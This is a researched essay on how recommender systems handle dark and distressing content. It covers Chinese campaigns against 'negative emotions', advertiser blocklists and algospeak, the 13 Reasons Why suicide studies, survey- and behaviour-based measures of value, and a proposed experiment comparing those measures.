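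Other articles address problems that critics of engagement ranking would recognize. Companies may not build models that lead users into addiction, and they must let users switch off personalized recommendations. The rules also encourage companies to scatter content, which resembles TikTok's plan. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate hot searches and rankings to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to promote state-approved values in those same places.

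The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, ran a campaign against pessimistic short videos in December 2023, as Confino (2023) reported in *China's fears over the economy and its Gen Z 'lying flat'*. On 22 September 2025, the regulator began a broader two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". Inspectors were to check trending topics, rankings, recommendations and comments.

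Much of the list in Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* would be uncontroversial elsewhere: false reports of disasters, forged government announcements, publishing people's private details, and raw footage of gore, animal abuse and self-harm. The list also includes claims that hard work or education is useless, exaggeration of isolated negative cases, and memes in which people belittle themselves too much. An inspector can check whether a flood report is false, but whether a joke about being a failure is too gloomy is a matter of taste.

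According to Wang's *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (2025), the criteria were so vague that platforms throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately to be safe. Egypt Independent reports that the regulator had disciplined Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu that same month over content in their trending topics, and that one complaint was about celebrity trivia. A platform loses very little by removing a harmless post, since few people will notice, but it risks a penalty by leaving up a post the regulator dislikes.

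The best-known person affected was Zhang Xuefeng, who gives advice on education and had 65 million followers across several platforms. All his accounts disappeared on the campaign's first day. The authorities did not say why, but Wang thinks it was probably because he often talked about how hard it is for graduates to find jobs. The accounts came back a month later, also without explanation, and in his first livestream Zhang said that every university subject had great potential. If Wang is right, the campaign removed a warning that could have helped students choose a degree and replaced it with more cheerful but less useful advice.

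Platforms also removed creators who filmed themselves "lying flat", which means opting out of the competition for careers and status. Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the video site Bilibili cited "content violations" without giving details, according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). Major platforms promoted stories of young people staying optimistic in low-paid jobs. Some lying-flat videos may well have been cheerful, such as one of a man happy to work two days a week and fish for the other five, but a government that wants people to work would still object to them.

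The Star's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026) reports that a month-long Chinese campaign around the Lunar New Year of February 2026 treated "fear of marriage" and "anxiety about childbirth" as leading examples of negative emotions. The government is trying to raise the birth rate, and China's population had just fallen for the fourth year running. El País' *China quiere un 'mundo feliz' en internet* (2026) adds that the campaign also covered mass-produced scripts that exaggerate family conflicts to attract traffic, including stories of parents who favour one child. Mass production is a fair complaint, but software looking for stories about parental favouritism would also find serious works on the subject, such as *King Lear*.

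We don't know how much gloomy material these campaigns removed. Cowhig (2026) translates an article by a senior propaganda official, who counts 828 million items removed and action against 170 million accounts in more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025, but those totals include other content, such as fraud and pornography. There is also no good evidence that the campaigns made anyone feel better. NTU's *In China, expressing overly negative emotions on social media* (2025), a summary of a BBC report, mentions concern that young people's mental health could suffer if they lose an outlet for their despondency, but this is a prediction.

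China is an extreme case, and its censors would probably have removed some of this material on other grounds. A streaming service that demoted sad films would not be doing the same thing. But the Chinese campaigns show how easily a rule about tone extends to true statements that someone in authority finds inconvenient, particularly when platforms must guess what the rule means. China Media Project asks how anyone is supposed to distinguish ordinary negativity from incitement to it, and the regulator's notice doesn't seem to explain how.

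### Why platforms use indirect signals

Private companies also have reasons for limiting uncomfortable material that have little to do with what users want. Tom Cunningham, first author on the workshop report about non-engagement signals, discusses these reasons in an essay on ranking by engagement. He counts nudity, bad language, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics as "sensitive" content. Demoting clickbait tends to make people return more often, because clickbait disappoints them, but demoting sensitive content often makes them return less. When platforms have asked users about sensitive content, users have responded more favourably to it than the companies hoped.

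Platforms limit sensitive content partly because it causes trouble with advertisers, app stores, journalists, regulators and investors. Cunningham thinks many decision-makers also sincerely feel a duty not to amplify harmful material. But he says companies don't want to be seen judging what is good or harmful, especially in politics.

A company can demote a pattern of behaviour that tends to go with unwanted material, such as a certain kind of sharing, and still say that it has no view on the content. Cunningham finds this odd, because it would be more efficient to feed the pattern into a classifier with other evidence and demote what the classifier identifies.

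The indirect method can demote more innocent posts than hateful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and that 60% of the hateful posts and 10% of the rest spread in a certain pattern. Demoting everything that spreads this way catches 300 hateful posts and 950 others, so about three quarters of the demoted posts are innocent. Which innocent posts are demoted depends on the pattern. If it is rapid sharing with hundreds of comments, they may include news of a death in a small town, which can spread much as a vicious rumour does.

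Surveys can also become indirect signals. Cunningham writes that platforms try several wordings of a question and choose between them by comparing the answers with internal measures of quality and sensitivity. This helps explain why some have asked users whether a post is "good for the world". If a company keeps only the questions that give the answers it wanted, those answers are no longer independent evidence of what users value, although the company can still present them that way.

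Cunningham mostly reports what he has seen in the industry, and much of it would be hard to check from outside. His list leaves out death, grief and illness, but the pressures he describes, especially advertisers' worries, extend to those subjects too.

### Advertisers and the words creators avoid

An airline reasonably does not want its advertisement next to a report of a plane crash, and readers lose nothing if it advertises elsewhere. But advertisers buy space on millions of pages and videos at a time, so they rely on general rules about subjects and words.

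YouTube's advertiser rules determine whether a video can carry full advertising or little to none. For years, videos on sensitive subjects such as suicide, self-harm and domestic abuse risked losing most of their income even when they contained nothing graphic. In January 2026, YouTube revised the rules so that dramatized or non-graphic treatments of several of these subjects could earn full revenue. The test is now how a video treats its subject rather than what the subject is. This suits difficult art much better, since a short film about an abusive marriage no longer has to be classed with footage of a beating.

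These rules determine what a video earns, not where it ranks. But if a creator who makes a living from YouTube earns less from a video about her brother's death than from one about her kitchen, she has a reason to make more videos about kitchens. Videos about grief can therefore become scarcer even if no ranking system demotes them.

News publishers face a cruder filter, because many advertisers keep their ads off pages that contain any word on a blocklist. A list that includes "shooting" blocks ads on a report of a massacre and also on an interview about shooting a film. In the spring of 2020, many advertisers blocked "coronavirus", and newspapers lost income on stories their readers needed. People can still read blocked stories, but the lost advertising makes careful coverage of a disaster less profitable than coverage of most other subjects.

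Creators on TikTok and YouTube replace words they think filters will penalize, saying "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "SA" for sexual assault. Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for a 2023 paper on this "algospeak". The creators found moderation hard to predict and changed their wording to keep videos from being removed or shown to fewer people. Interviews can't establish which words are actually penalized, but these show that believing a word is penalized is enough to make creators avoid it.

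Avoiding words that filters might suppress also causes problems. A woman searching for other survivors of rape may not find a video that never uses the word, and a speaker who has to call her brother's death "unaliving" can sound as though she is joking about it. Software that looks for "suicide" in order to show a helpline number may also miss a video that avoids the term.

### The case for limits

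Some dark material does serious harm, and platforms are right to restrict it. Autoplay can show footage of a real killing, without warning, to someone who never chose to see it. Detailed descriptions of suicide methods endanger a small number of viewers, and the rest would lose very little without them. An algorithm that shows a depressed fourteen-year-old hours of hopeless videos is also harder to defend than a library that owns *The Bell Jar*.

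The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, released on 31 March 2017, shows how hard it can be to measure such harm. It follows a schoolgirl who kills herself and leaves tapes explaining why, and the first version showed her death in detail. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues compared American suicide rates before and after the release and found that the rate among people aged 10 to 17 was about 29% higher in April 2017 than expected from the earlier trend and the season. They estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. The rise was mainly among boys, which was unexpected for a series about a girl.

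Daniel Romer reanalysed the same data in 2020, using a different method to remove the national trend, which was already rising. He found that the increase among boys in April was no greater than the one in March, before the series came out. He concluded that monthly national figures could not easily support a claim of harm. Those figures also don't record who watched the series. Romer's result considerably weakens the case against *13 Reasons Why*, but it doesn't show that the series was safe, because a few deaths caused by it would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

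The family of a fifteen-year-old girl who died in 2017 sued Netflix, arguing that the company had failed to warn viewers about the series and that its algorithm had steered the series towards vulnerable young people. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in January 2022 under a state law that protects speech on public issues, and treated the recommendations as part of how Netflix distributed the series. The decision did not settle whether the recommendations had hurt anyone.

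Making a series available is different from recommending it to a particular teenager, whatever the legal status of each. A service can keep *13 Reasons Why* in its catalogue for people who look for it without placing it at the top of a child's home page. It can also change the most dangerous part, as Netflix did when it cut the suicide scene in 2019. This is a much narrower remedy than demoting everything sad.

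Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has taken a similar approach to children's feeds. Its guidance under the Online Safety Act covers content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom expects services where such content is a risk to make it less prominent in those feeds. Because the guidance says "promotes", it should not cover a novel or film in which a character is depressed, or a teenager's honest account of her own illness, but a classifier that only detects sadness could not tell these apart from content that promotes depression.

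### Painful memories

A platform that cared only about how people feel would still have to decide when to measure their feelings. In *Designing for the Bittersweet*, Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker (2022) studied Facebook's Memories feature, which shows people their own old posts and photographs. In 2019 they interviewed 20 Americans who had recently seen a memory connected with something painful, such as a death or the end of a relationship.

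One of them, a stay-at-home father called Jeremy, was having a hard time with his son when Facebook showed him a photograph of his own father, who had died 18 years earlier. He talked to his sister, who had been shown the same picture, and cried as he went to sleep. But he also felt that his father was telling him to keep going, and he found the experience beautiful and uplifting. If Facebook had scored the recommendation by Jeremy's mood that night, it might well have counted the recommendation as a failure.

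The earlier research that Lustig and colleagues review suggests that Jeremy's reaction is not unusual. Systems that prompt people to look back on their lives generally improve well-being, whether the memories are positive or negative. But painful memories may lower a person's mood at first, and some people need to reflect further before they benefit. Suppose a photograph lowers someone's mood by two points tonight and raises it by half a point on each of the next seven days. A system that learned from tonight's bedtime measurement would stop showing the photograph, even though its total effect over the eight days is +1.5 points.

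The benefit isn't guaranteed. Some people dwell on distressing events, which can damage their health, and a system that keeps bringing those events back may prevent them from forgetting. Nostalgia also tends to be more bitter for people who worry a lot. Other studies describe how upsetting unexpected reminders of an ex-partner or a dead friend can be. Lustig and colleagues found that it mattered whether people expected the memory and where they were when they saw it. A photograph of a dead parent may be welcome at home on the anniversary and unbearable five minutes before a meeting, so the same picture can deserve different scores in different contexts.

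This research is limited as evidence about films and news. People have a connection with a photograph of their father that they don't have with strangers in a documentary, and looking at it takes seconds. Konrad also worked at Meta, which runs the feature. But some people in the interviews wanted to see what was meaningful to them even if it hurt, and a mood target ignores such viewers. Others preferred to avoid the pain even if facing it might make them happier later.

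## Can any measure separate valued dark works from compulsive viewing?

The most direct way to find out whether a painful film or photograph was worth seeing is to ask the person who saw it. Facebook has asked users whether posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked viewers how satisfied they were with its recommendations. But small differences in wording or timing can change what the question measures.

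### Filling in the missing answers

People don't open an app to fill in surveys, and they stop answering if surveys appear too often. Partnership on AI adds that some kinds of people answer more than others, and that voluntary surveys provide little information about how any one person's views change. It suggests paying a panel of users to answer a question every day.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook predicts viewers' survey answers about short videos. Each day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. A small additional model learns to predict these ratings from the main ranking model's predictions of likes and other responses, along with information about the user and the video. Facebook uses it to estimate a rating for every user and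 video, then moves videos with high estimates up modestly and those with low estimates down.

Meta compared the model with the rule of thumb it had used before.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches, so always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is clearly better, although more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

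Dark videos are probably a small part of the total, so these averages could hide serious errors on them. A model that was right 72% of the time on other videos, but only 50% of the time (no better than chance) on the 2% that were dark, would still score 71.6% overall. There is also reason to expect such errors, because the model works largely from predicted engagement. If a war report and a crash clip attract similar behaviour, the model can use only its other information to tell them apart.

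Asking viewers whether a video interested them doesn't show whether they valued it, because someone can be very interested in plane crashes and still regret staying up to watch a video about one. Asking "Was this video worth your time?" comes much closer to measuring that.

### When to ask

These surveys appear right after the video, while the viewer still remembers it. That can be too early to capture the value of a painful film, as it can be with painful memories on Facebook. Suppose a viewer rates a harrowing film three out of five and a comedy four, each right after watching. A month later, he might rate the harrowing film five and the comedy three, reversing their order.

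A question asked right after viewing can also overstate the value of doom content. The woman on the video app might watch 180 clips of 20 seconds each. If the app asks about one clip, she may truthfully say it was worth 20 seconds. Her regret is about the whole hour, so to record it the app would have to ask about the session, ideally the next morning.

But waiting a month to ask has drawbacks. She may not remember the clips at all by then, which wouldn't mean she regretted watching them. The man may have read reviews and adjusted his opinion to match. Fewer people will reply, and those who do may be the ones the film impressed. The answers will also come too late for ranking today's news, though not for ranking films that stay in a catalogue for years.

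A service could survey a small paid panel on the night of viewing and again a month later to learn how opinions usually shift. If the panel's scores for bleak dramas rose by 0.8 points on average, the service could add 0.8 to other viewers' first-night scores. This adjustment would help less if the average combined viewers who came to admire a film with viewers who kept having nightmares about it.

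### Retentive Relevance

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes asking users, straight after a video, how likely they are to return "to view more posts like this". The researchers, who all worked at Meta, interviewed eight people to check that they understood the question. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, along with similar numbers of answers to the questions about interest and worth. The surveys covered videos that people had skipped as well as ones they had watched, which avoids the usual bias towards people who chose the item.

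Answers to the new question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, so it overlaps with the older questions without duplicating them.

Bakhshi and colleagues then tested which question best predicted whether a user would come back to watch videos the next day. A model based on users' past and same-day activity, among other things, was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the answer about interest raised it only to 78.2% and the "worth your time" answer left it at 78.0%.

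The researchers take this as evidence for their question, and it also suggests that next-day return is a poor measure of worth. Once we know a user's habits, her opinion of whether a video was worth her time barely helps us predict whether she will return the next day. One video may be too small a part of her experience to matter. But the question about returning also followed a single video, and it predicted well, perhaps because users were forecasting their own return.

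For dark content, a forecast of whether a viewer will return could be wrong in both directions. Our two viewers might honestly answer all three questions as follows.

| Question | The woman, after a crash clip | The man, after the Holocaust film |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match your interests? | A lot | A moderate amount |
| Was it worth your time? | Barely | Completely |
| Will you return for more like this? | Very likely | Unlikely |

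Someone who compulsively watches dark clips may expect to return the next night whether or not she wants to, while someone who valued a dark film may not want to watch another for some time. Asking viewers whether they valued what they watched would rank the film above the clip, but asking whether they expect to return soon would not. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) makes the general point that people may return to a system without valuing it, citing earlier work in which they returned out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

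Bakhshi and colleagues also trained a model to predict the answers and tested it in a live feed for 14 days. It moved a video up when the estimated chance of a favourable answer was above 76%, and down when it was below 38%. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (margin of error 0.026%), while reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. These falls are better evidence than the rise in sessions that users benefited, although a feed that dropped worthwhile but upsetting videos might produce them too.

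The researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value to users. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms withhold each design change from some users for at least 12 months and publish the comparison. That would show whether an early gain lasts, but it wouldn't separate value from habit if it measured only whether people kept coming back, since a habit can easily last a year.

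Whether users return to a specific work may be a better measure of its value than whether they return to the app. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender that learns from what users go back to on Pinterest, a site where people save pictures and ideas. Going back to a saved essay about grief is more deliberate than opening an app at bedtime. But this measure would miss works that some people value highly and never want to see again, such as *Schindler's List*.

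### Working backwards from "See less often"

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to estimate value from users' behaviour without a survey. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and look for one action, called an anchor, that reliably reveals it. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

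A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one rarely used button can give meaning to everything else. Suppose that half of all recommended tweets are worthless to the people who receive them, and that people press the button on 1% of tweets. Since they never press it on a tweet they value, they must press it on 2% of the worthless ones. Now take only the tweets that people replied to, and suppose they pressed the button on 0.2% of those. If they press it on 2% of worthless tweets in this group too, a tenth of the group must be worthless:

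$$P(\text{worthless}\mid\text{reply})=\frac{0.002}{0.02}=0.1$$

A reply would then indicate a 90% chance that the user valued the tweet. The same calculation works for clicks, retweets or time spent looking.

The real calculation also has to account for how actions depend on one another. When the researchers applied it to three days of Twitter notifications, their first versions gave absurd results, in which most kinds of engagement made value less likely. They realized that people often open a tweet to see what it is before pressing "See less often". Once the model included this, every action except opting out of notifications raised the probability of value above its starting point of 0.5. A click raised it to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77, a reply to 0.93 and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 0.95.

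The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a user has done, pressing the button still carries some information about value.
- Pressing it doesn't lead to any of the other recorded actions.
- When someone does press it, the press is equally good evidence whether or not she opened the tweet first.

The model must also include everything else that affects whether people press the button, and for doom content it probably doesn't. Someone absorbed in crash clips is much less likely to press "See less often" than someone annoyed by an advertisement. Suppose viewers regret 70% of the clips but press the button on only 0.2% of them. With the numbers above, the model would estimate that they valued 90%. The high value it gives to lingering would make this error worse, because people can stare at a photograph of a dead body for 12 seconds without being glad they saw it.

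The rule about the anchor can fail for valued dark work. A reader may admire a report on a famine but press "See less often" because one such report a week is enough for her. The model would record that the report had no value to her.

Some of the starting figures are also guesses. The researchers assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm did. They warn that this method is rough, because an algorithm trained on clicks may attract more clicks for reasons other than value. They mainly checked whether the order of the actions looked sensible. Comparing the estimates with users' survey answers about what they value, as the researchers suggest, would be a much stronger test.

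### Value that brings people back later

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of return visits instead of a button. It proposes that impulsive viewing can bring someone back soon but has no lasting effect, while useful content keeps bringing people back in the long run. If the two effects fade at different speeds, a model can estimate each from the pattern of visits.

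Suppose an impulsive session's pull on the user to return halves every day, while a useful session's pull halves every 30 days. After a week, less than 1% of the impulsive session's pull remains, compared with about 85% of the useful session's. A platform that looked only at the next day would be comparing 50% with 98%, which are much harder to tell apart when other things also affect visits.

This measure suits difficult art better than next-day return does, since a great film may be the reason someone keeps a subscription for months. However, it's hard to attribute a visit three weeks later to one film when the subscriber has watched 20 other things since. Doom content violates the model's main assumption whenever watching it becomes a habit. If the woman has opened the app at 11 every night for a year, the model would count that lasting pull as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues tested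 their approach on synthetic data, which can't show how quickly real people's compulsions fade.

### Predicting appreciation before anyone watches

These methods do little for a bleak new film that people keep passing over. Another approach is to predict from the film itself whether viewers will find it meaningful.

Motamedi, Kholgh and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting movies' eudaimonic and hedonic scores*, give each film a eudaimonic score for the depth of its message and a hedonic score for how much fun it is. A film such as *Manchester by the Sea*, about a man whose children have died, could score high on the first and low on the second. Researchers had previously obtained these scores through questionnaires, which take a long time. Motamedi and colleagues collected 3,699 sets of answers from 370 people about 709 films, then tried to predict the scores from catalogue information, sound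 and images.

That is only about five people per film. If individual scores for a film have a standard deviation of one point, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.45. Two films' averages would have to differ by more than 1.2 points for us to be confident that the difference was real. A prediction can also match these scores well without measuring quality. If viewers generally find dramas more meaningful than comedies, software could do well just by recognizing dramas, yet be unable to tell a profound film about a massacre from a pompous one. It would be more useful to test whether the software can rank films within the same genre.

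In *Intended Movie Experience*, Golubovikj, Mokryn and Tkalčič look for the same two qualities in the emotions that reviewers express. Their method makes better use of remarks like the "sick feeling" in the *Pearl Harbor* review, because they want to learn what kind of experience a film offers instead of whether the reviewer liked it. But it requires reviews, which a neglected film may not have.

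*Prediction of eudaimonic and hedonic orientation of movie watcher* uses 3,499 ratings from 350 people to predict how much each person looks for meaning and how much for fun. A service could combine these predictions with predictions about films, and offer a new, potentially meaningful film to people who tend to want one. Even if the predictions were only moderately accurate, the service could find the film's audience without showing it to everybody. It shouldn't treat a film's predicted score as proof of value, because film-makers would soon learn which features raise the score, such as certain kinds of slow piano music.

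### Asking for a devastating film

A viewer could also just tell the service what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "Never recommend me war movies" or a wish to avoid politics after 8 p.m. It adds a term for the request to the usual score:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r)=\text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i)+w\,v(u,i,r)$$

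The first term comes from user *u*'s past behaviour. The second, *v*, estimates how satisfied she would be with item *i* given her request *r*, and *w* sets how much the request counts. Having a large language model judge every film for every request would be far too slow, so the researchers had it judge films against simulated requests in advance and trained a faster model on 220,000 of these judgements. This model can search a whole catalogue instead of only reordering the items already on the screen, so a viewer who has never watched a tragedy could ask for one and get it.

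Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, each spent eight minutes looking for films with this system and eight minutes with ordinary genre and decade filters. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 with the system and 3.2 with the filters, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 and 4.9. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%, while the share they marked as interesting was about the same (16% and 14%).

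The participants were film enthusiasts who chose films without watching them, so we can't learn from the study whether any of them were glad to have asked. People may also like a control because it makes them feel in charge. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, cite research in which fake controls could increase satisfaction, and other research in which users didn't notice large effects of real ones. The fall in films already seen is harder to explain this way. The catalogue consisted mainly of well-known films, which the language models had probably encountered in training. The models might be much worse at recognizing that an obscure new film is devastating.

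"No disaster news after ten" is a particularly promising request because the viewer can make it at noon. The evening's temptations have less influence on decisions made in advance, as with choosing a film for next Wednesday. The rule would help her only if the app still applied it at midnight, when she might want to switch it off. The app could delay that change by ten minutes, which would still let her follow news of an earthquake near her family.

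Requests about the mix of a feed are harder. Carroll and colleagues' system doesn't handle requests for half the recommendations to be of one kind, so it couldn't follow an instruction to show at most one sad video in ten. TikTok had this sort of limit in mind when it tried to break up runs of sad videos.

Platforms have begun to offer such controls. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a page where users can see and edit the topics that shape their Reels. In February 2026, Threads let users in some countries change their feed for three days by publishing a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Someone grieving a miscarriage may not want to ask publicly for fewer posts about it, and is likely to need the change to last longer than three days.

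Few people may use such features. At Partnership on AI's workshop in 2020, staff who ran recommenders said only one or two percent of their users adjusted a control. Carroll and colleagues cite later work which found that people rarely use controls and that the controls often don't work. Plain-language requests may be used more and work better, but even if 20% of users made them, the default ranking would still determine what the other 80% saw. Requests also can't help a viewer who doesn't know she would love a bleak film, unless she asks for something unfamiliar.

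### An experiment

The measures described here make different predictions about the same items, so a researcher could compare them directly. A service such as YouTube would suit this comparison because it carries both full-length films and short clips. The researcher would choose 60 dark items: 20 serious dramas, 20 documentaries or news reports, and 20 disaster compilations.

For each item, the researcher would recruit 100 people who had just chosen to watch some of it, because people paid to watch crash clips aren't watching compulsively. She would also recruit 50 people who had seen the title on their screen and passed it over. She would describe the content to them and pay them to try it, with the same payment if they stopped early. Their answers would help show what people think of works they would otherwise avoid.

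Everyone would rate three statements from 1 to 7, straight away and again after a month:

- I enjoyed it.
- I found it moving or meaningful.
- I wish I had spent the time on something else.

Those who had watched by choice would also answer the third statement about their whole session. The first survey would add the "worth your time" question and the one about returning for more. Watch time and return visits would come from the service's logs. The second survey would let people say they didn't remember the item. A random fifth of participants would get only the second survey, to check whether giving an opinion on the night influences the one people give later.

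If answers to a question typically vary by 1.5 points, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.15, and losing 30 people before the second survey would raise it only to 0.18. The larger danger is that those 30 differ from the rest, so the researcher should pay participants well to complete the second survey. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a news platform for researchers that keeps its surveys short by using one question per topic and rotating the topics over five weeks. The researcher could use similar short surveys to keep in touch with participants.

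She would then rank the 60 items by each measure and count how often two rankings agreed on which of two items was better. Of the 1,770 possible pairs, the most informative are the 400 that match a drama with a disaster compilation. Suppose watch time ranked the compilation higher in 300 of these, and regret after a month ranked the drama higher in 320. If we take the later answers as the standard, watch time would be misleading in at least 220 pairs.

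Comparing the two surveys would show whether platforms need to ask again later. If "worth your time" on the night gave nearly the same order as regret a month later, the immediate question would be enough. If the dramas rose in the ranking over the month and the compilations fell, a model trained on immediate answers would go on underrating the dramas however many answers it had. The researcher could also train a model on 40 of the items and test how well it predicted the later answers for the other 20, including answers from people who had at first passed them over.
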